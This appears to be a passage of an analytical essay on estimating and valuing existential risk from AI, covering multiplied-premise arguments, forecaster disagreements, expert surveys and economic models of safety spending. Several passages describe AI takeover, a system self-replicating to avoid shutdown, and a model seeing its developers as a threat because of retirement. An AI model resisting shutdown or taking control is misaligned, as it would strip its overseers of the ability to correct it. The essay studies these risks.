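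Critics accepted this arithmetic but objected to the headline figure. It is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does. If there were 200 worlds, half with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and half with a 50% risk, about 50 would suffer one. Somebody who didn't know which world they lived in should therefore act as if the risk were 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 3%.

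One critic calculated the arithmetic mean of the essay's simulations as 9.65%, six times the headline estimate. Independent sampling should leave the arithmetic mean at 18.7%, so the simulation must also have differed from the simple product in some other way.

The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why nobody has found alien civilisations, and it suits that question better than it suits AI risk. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there would be 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average would be 5 billion, even though there would be a 50% chance of none. With AI, the numbers being averaged are already probabilities of catastrophe, so their average is the overall probability of catastrophe.

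The essay's advice about research holds despite this objection. If some plausible worlds are fairly safe and others are extremely dangerous, it is valuable to find out which kind we live in. The most useful question was whether a misaligned system with some power would go on to disempower humanity. The experts' average answer was 76%, while everyone else's works out to about 48%. This step accounts for a little over half of the difference between the experts' overall estimate and the full group's, not almost all of it as the essay claims. Putting the experts' answer into the full group's product raises it from 18.7% to 24.9%, compared with the experts' 29.6%.

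The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project built an interactive model of Carlsmith's argument in the software Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises or choose those of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he worked. The reviewers' median overall estimate was about 9%, but their estimates varied widely.

The modellers also started with Carlsmith's 5% and made each of the six numbers more and more uncertain. The median result fell to about 0.75%, while the arithmetic mean hardly changed. The reason is a standard formula for the average of a product:

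E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

Here cov, the covariance, is zero if two steps are unrelated and positive if their probabilities tend to be high together. Extra uncertainty about unrelated steps therefore does not change the average risk. If the steps are positively correlated, as in the example of a world that handles AI well or badly, the average risk is higher than simple multiplication gives.

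The model can also combine Carlsmith's argument with broader evidence, such as how often people have been right about past catastrophes or revolutionary technologies. If his premises imply a 5% risk and the broader evidence implies 1%, weighting them equally gives 3%. Workshop participants suggested equal weights, which gave the broader evidence more influence than the model's default settings did.

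### What happened in similar cases?

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* relies entirely on this broader kind of evidence. It uses reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI in some way. Freitas-Groff uses some classes to estimate how likely extinction is, and others to estimate how much of humanity's resources AI might end up controlling.

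| Reference class | Weighted average for extinction | Weighted average for control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| New species far more intelligent than existing ones | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other possible causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | |
| Major or threatening inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Governments and companies, compared with individuals | | 20% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | |

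The estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 0.01% to about 17%, depending on how the classes are combined, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. For control of resources, the estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages between 16% and 26%.

These ranges are wide because each comparison fits AI poorly, for a different reason. Asteroids don't pursue goals. Humans have driven many species extinct, but Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

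The figure for inventions depends heavily on how people count them. Under the starting assumption that Freitas-Groff uses, *n* threatening inventions without an extinction imply that the chance of extinction from the next one is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Counting 10 such inventions gives an estimate of 4.5%, and counting 80 gives 0.6%. Because nobody has observed a human extinction, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption and the number of inventions counted.

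Freitas-Groff expected the total existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between the range for extinction and the range for AI control of resources. Where it lies depends largely on whether AI's control would be irreversible. An expected AI share of 20% could mean that AI will certainly control a fifth of the world's resources, which people might tolerate or later reverse, or that there is a one-in-five chance of AI controlling all of them permanently.

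### Where forecasters part ways

Another way to find the decisive premises is to bring together people who disagree. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

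Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would by then outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every important domain, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

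Even after allowing for the chance that powerful AI never arrives, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 170. Four separate disagreements, none of them enormous, could multiply to produce this gap. If they contributed equally, each would be a factor of 3.6, as when one group says 20% and the other says 72%.

Much of the dispute was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But this question also covered large falls in population and very low well-being, so the longer period only partly explains why their estimates were closer.

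Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if such evidence appeared, and the worried group would relax somewhat if it didn't. Yet the institute expected the answer to one of its most informative questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

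Track records have not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

### Surveys before and after recent progress

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 published researchers in October 2023. In one version of the question, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

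More recent results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard University that was asked nearly the same question before a talk on the subject. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Growiec and Prettner cite a much lower figure from the forecasting platform Metaculus. In March 2026, its users gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, but that question left out disempowerment.

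People who attend events about AI risk, or build careers around it, are more likely to have been worried already. Carlsmith acknowledged that this applied to him and to the people he discussed AI with most. But many AI experts have had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Growiec and Prettner report that differences in this exposure partly explain why experts disagree about the risk. It's unclear whether learning these ideas makes people worried or worried people seek them out.

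The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their forecasts of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey result is evidence of concern but not of any particular probability, since researchers might want a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction or a high risk of something less serious.

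Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected human-level AI earlier tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of capability growth. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

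| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' median answers make a catastrophe this century five times as likely if progress is rapid, mainly because people would have less time to adapt. The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a median 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

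The existential risk also depends on the chance of recovery. The next table combines the experts' figures for 2100 with two invented values for that chance.

| | 90% chance of recovery | 99% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 0.1% |

Someone who expects rapid progress but is 99% confident of recovery gets a lower estimate than someone who expects slow progress and is 90% confident of recovery. The table leaves out any loss of control that happens without mass deaths.

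## How much depends on the value placed on avoiding extinction?

The climate debate ended with the question of how bad it would be to lose everything, which no one could answer with climate science. The same question arises for AI. Two people who agree that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, because they may place different values on avoiding extinction.

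### The price of a 1% risk

When American government agencies decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, they value a life at about $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that at this rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head (about $85,000). Jones compares the risk to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit the deaths, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

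The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, people spend a share *s* of output every year for *T* years, and then the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Its probability is

δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(*Ts*)]

where δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ (phi) is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of that removable share that one full year's output would eliminate.

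| Quantity | Main value | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share that money could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by a year's output (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a remaining lifetime, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives (*T*) | 10 | 5–20 |

Jones also sets relative risk aversion at 2 and discounts the future at about 1% a year. With the main values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If ξ is 20%, the best share falls to 7.2%. If ξ is 80%, the best share also falls, to 12.5%, because less spending is needed.

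The best amount can also be zero. Roughly, spending is worthwhile only if ξ × *T* × *W* is greater than 1, where *W* is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of output. With the main values, *W* is 0.6 and the product is 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. In the full model, the best amount is also zero for any risk below about 0.24% when the other parameters keep their main values.

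Jones ran 10 million simulations with values from the ranges in the table. In 65% of them the best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP, and in 33% it was to spend nothing. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. These results place no value on future generations. But nobody has measured φ or ξ, so the 65% mostly reflects the ranges Jones chose.

One per cent of American GDP is around $290 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the whole world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely risen since, but 1% of American GDP is several thousand times the 2020 figure.

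### Would the money buy safety?

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. Jones treats safety as something people can buy without slowing AI development. If they have to slow it down instead, they lose whatever they would have gained from having AI's benefits sooner.

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the debate over Jones's paper at a conference, thinks slowing AI dramatically is the only method anyone now has for reducing the risk. He doesn't expect that to happen, because AI is too valuable, but he finds its value reassuring. In the argument he heard, a superintelligence kills people because they threaten its existence. But people have little reason to threaten something so useful, so Gans concludes that it would have to lose its economic value before it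 had a motive to kill. He is more worried about people misusing AI before then.

This argument addresses only one version of the danger. The superintelligence MIRI describes might kill people to take their resources. Even if AI as a whole stays valuable, companies retire particular models as soon as they have better ones, so a system that wanted to survive could still see its developers as a threat.

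Governments may also be unwilling to pay what Jones's model recommends. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on deflecting asteroids, which has cut the chance of one wiping out the American population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. Yet in a survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do this work.

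People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier also points to free-riding. A country that pays for safety research protects everyone, so other countries can let it pay, and if it slows its own AI development, they may speed up theirs. These are reasons to expect too little spending, but they don't show that the right amount is small.

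### Would faster growth be worth the risk?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked instead how large a risk of human extinction people should accept from AI that could make them much richer. The answer depends heavily on relative risk aversion, η. The table shows how good a year of life is at different levels of consumption, on a scale where being dead is 0. Jones chose the scale so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption.

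| Consumption | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 1.4 | −93 |
| Today's | 6 | 6 |
| 10 times today's | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times today's | 10 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

The η = 1 column uses logarithmic utility, 6 + ln *c*, which rises without limit. The η = 2 column uses 7 − 1/*c*, which stays below 7. With η = 2, even infinite consumption would raise utility by only a sixth above today's level, so it makes little sense to risk the life we have now for it.

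Weitzman's result came from the low-consumption end of the same utility curve. With η = 2, losing 99% of consumption does 99 units of harm, while no gain in consumption can add more than 1 unit of benefit. A higher η favours caution in both models, in Weitzman's by making large losses worse and in Jones's by making further gains less valuable. Nordhaus and Millner objected to infinite losses near zero consumption, but their objection does not apply to Jones, because he treats extinction as a finite loss.

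Suppose that using AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With η = 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With η = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not start, even with η = 1.

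Jones then considered a one-time risk at the moment people adopt AI. The alternative to adopting it is ordinary growth of 2% a year. The next table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| η | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra money does, so they can justify a much larger gamble. But the calculation compares using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower.

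### A planner who accepts almost no risk

In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Growiec and Prettner consider more ways for AI to go wrong. AI that can do all valuable work may never arrive, or it may arrive and leave people in charge. If it takes over, it may be misaligned from the start, or it may start out aligned but cause extinction later because it can't be corrected when circumstances change. Only a system that is both aligned and correctable leads to "cornucopia", in which the economy grows at perhaps 30% a year and everyone survives. If each of the four steps to disaster has a 50% chance, the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is 19%.

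They then ask what a planner who wanted the best for humanity would accept. In their main case, η is 1.5, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and growth without an AI takeover is 1.75%.

| Danger | When the planner would accept it |
|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | If the chance is below 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | If it is at least 196 years away |
| A risk that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption | Never |

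The planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction with η = 1, but only about a 1 in 90,000 chance with η = 2.

These limits are far stricter than Jones's, and risk aversion explains only part of the difference. The results imply an assumption that today's consumption is about 47,000 times what people need to survive. With η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones used six times. If Growiec and Prettner's planner valued life as Jones does and nothing else changed, the acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. The claim that realistic risk aversion rules out almost any gamble therefore depends on an extremely high value of life.

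Their estimates of what people should pay depend less on the value placed on avoiding extinction. With η = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80%. The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds, because the economy would be growing by 30% a year, and people who gave up 87.5% would be back to today's consumption in about seven years. But like Jones's $100,000, these figures assume that paying would remove the risk entirely, which may not be possible.

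### Counting people who do not exist yet

So far, we have treated extinction as bad mainly because it kills people who are already alive. Jones points out that his earlier model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that the risk of extinction is worse. Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone explains why, since the second war also prevents all future generations. How much worse that makes it depends on how many future people we count.

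The table assumes that the present population is 8 billion and that the survivors of the smaller war rebuild without any loss to later generations.

| Future people who count | Lives lost if 99% die | Lives lost if everyone dies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 billion | 8 billion | 1.01 |
| One generation of 8 billion | 7.92 billion | 16 billion | 2 |
| 100 such generations | 7.92 billion | 808 billion | 102 |
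| 10^16 people | 7.92 billion | 10 million billion | 1.3 million |

Somebody in the top row has almost no reason to care whether humanity recovers from such a war, while for somebody in the bottom row, recovery is nearly all that matters. In Jones's spending model, valuing even one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

But concern for the future does not always favour caution. If AI permanently halved the death rate, future people would benefit too. When Jones put much more weight on the future, the largest acceptable risk in that case rose above 90%, even with η = 3.

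This result again assumes that people must use AI now or never. Suppose that using it today carries a 10% risk of extinction, that waiting 50 years would cut this to 1%, and that humanity could otherwise last a million years. Waiting would give up only 0.005% of the time with AI's benefits and avoid nine-tenths of the risk. For future generations, waiting is clearly better. Many people alive today would die before AI could help them, so they might reasonably prefer to use it now.

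### When tiny probabilities take over

If 10^16 future lives are at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10 billion lives on average. That is more than all the people alive today, so a small project with a slight chance of preventing extinction could seem more important than ending every disease that now exists. Many people take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

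It is hard to say exactly where. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has at least one of three unattractive features. Suppose you are certain to save a million lives, and somebody offers to lower your chance of success to 99% but multiply the number of lives by ten. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again cuts the probability by a hundredth of its value and multiplies the lives by ten. After 2,000 such trades, your chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 540 million.

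If you accept the final gamble, your theory is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. If you refuse one of the earlier trades, your theory is timid, because you pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to say that every trade is an improvement but the final gamble is still worse than the original certainty, which means A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

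One solution is to limit how much value any outcome can have. If no future could be worth more than 100 times the lives of everyone now alive, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would be worth at most 800,000 lives, and a one-in-a-trillion reduction less than one. (Jones limits how good one person's life can be, which does not limit the value of adding more people.) But this solution is timid, because someone close to the limit would refuse a slight extra risk in exchange for any number of additional happy lives. The answer also depends on where the limit is, just as Weitzman's depended on the value of a civilisation.

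Most of the debate about AI does not depend on a reckless theory, because the disputed estimates of existential risk are often between 0.1% and 20%, and governments routinely guard against much smaller risks. The paradox matters more to an individual researcher or donor, who might change the total risk by only one part in a billion.

### Does a dangerous future make safety less valuable?

The figure of 10^16 lives depends on the assumption that humanity will survive for a very long time if it avoids this catastrophe. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high should doubt that assumption. If the danger stays high, preventing extinction this century may only postpone it.

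Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century and each century of survival is equally valuable. Humanity will then survive for another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries on average, which is four centuries if the risk is 20%. Halving the risk for this century alone raises the average to only 4.5, a gain of 50 years. That gain would be well worth having, but not astronomically valuable.

The result changes completely if this is an unusually dangerous period and later centuries will be safer.

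| Risk in every later century | Average gain from halving a 20% risk this century |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 years |
| 1% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 100,000 years |

Thorstad considers this "time of perils" hypothesis poorly supported. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that his conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never fall to almost nothing, not just doubt that it will. Someone who is 90% confident in the top row and 10% confident in the bottom row should expect a gain of about 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the bottom row.

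AI is one of the main reasons to take the bottom row seriously. Aligned systems might protect people from pandemics, wars and other AI systems for a very long time. But the hypothesis holds only if that protection lasts, so relying on it requires a claim about permanence as strong as the claim that a bad regime could last for ever.

### Which policies need the existential premise?

Jones's case for spending a lot on safety does not depend on placing extra value on avoiding extinction. Because he adds up individual deaths, a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of the population counts as much as a 1% chance of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts put the chance of the smaller disaster this century at about 10% if AI progress is rapid, although Jones considers a risk that arrives within about a decade. Someone who is sure that humanity would recover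 can therefore support testing models before release, securing them against theft, monitoring AI agents and preparing for pandemics.

Very costly measures are harder to justify this way if the risk is small. The sceptics in the institute's earlier project put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Even if all of that risk fell within the next decade, the best amount to spend on protecting people now alive would be zero, using Jones's main values. Valuing one future generation as well would raise that amount to more than 4% of GDP.

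The case for halting AI development also depends on the value placed on avoiding extinction. With η = 2, a 5% chance of extinction is enough reason for people to give up rapid growth for their own sake. If AI would also double their lifespans, the risk would have to reach 29%. Below that, the case for a permanent halt depends on concern for future generations or on a different view of extinction. A temporary pause is much easier to defend, because people can still have the benefits later.

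The existential premise also affects which dangers should get priority. Suppose one programme lowers the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people by one percentage point, and another lowers the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. Counting only people now alive, the first saves 8 million lives on average and the second saves 800,000, so the first is ten times better. The second becomes better if we also count future people and they outnumber the present population by more than nine to one.

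The value of a statistical life can't measure how bad disempowerment would be, because disempowerment need not kill anyone. Lashkari lists concentrated power and the loss of meaningful work among the catastrophes that Jones's approach leaves out. Even a temporary loss of control could do serious harm, which is reason enough to limit what AI systems may decide and to ensure that people can overrule them. But a rule that people must never give up final control, even if AI would govern better and make everyone richer, needs a stronger defence. Its supporters have to argue that the loss of control would be permanent, and that a comfortable life without power would be bad enough to justify giving up those benefits.
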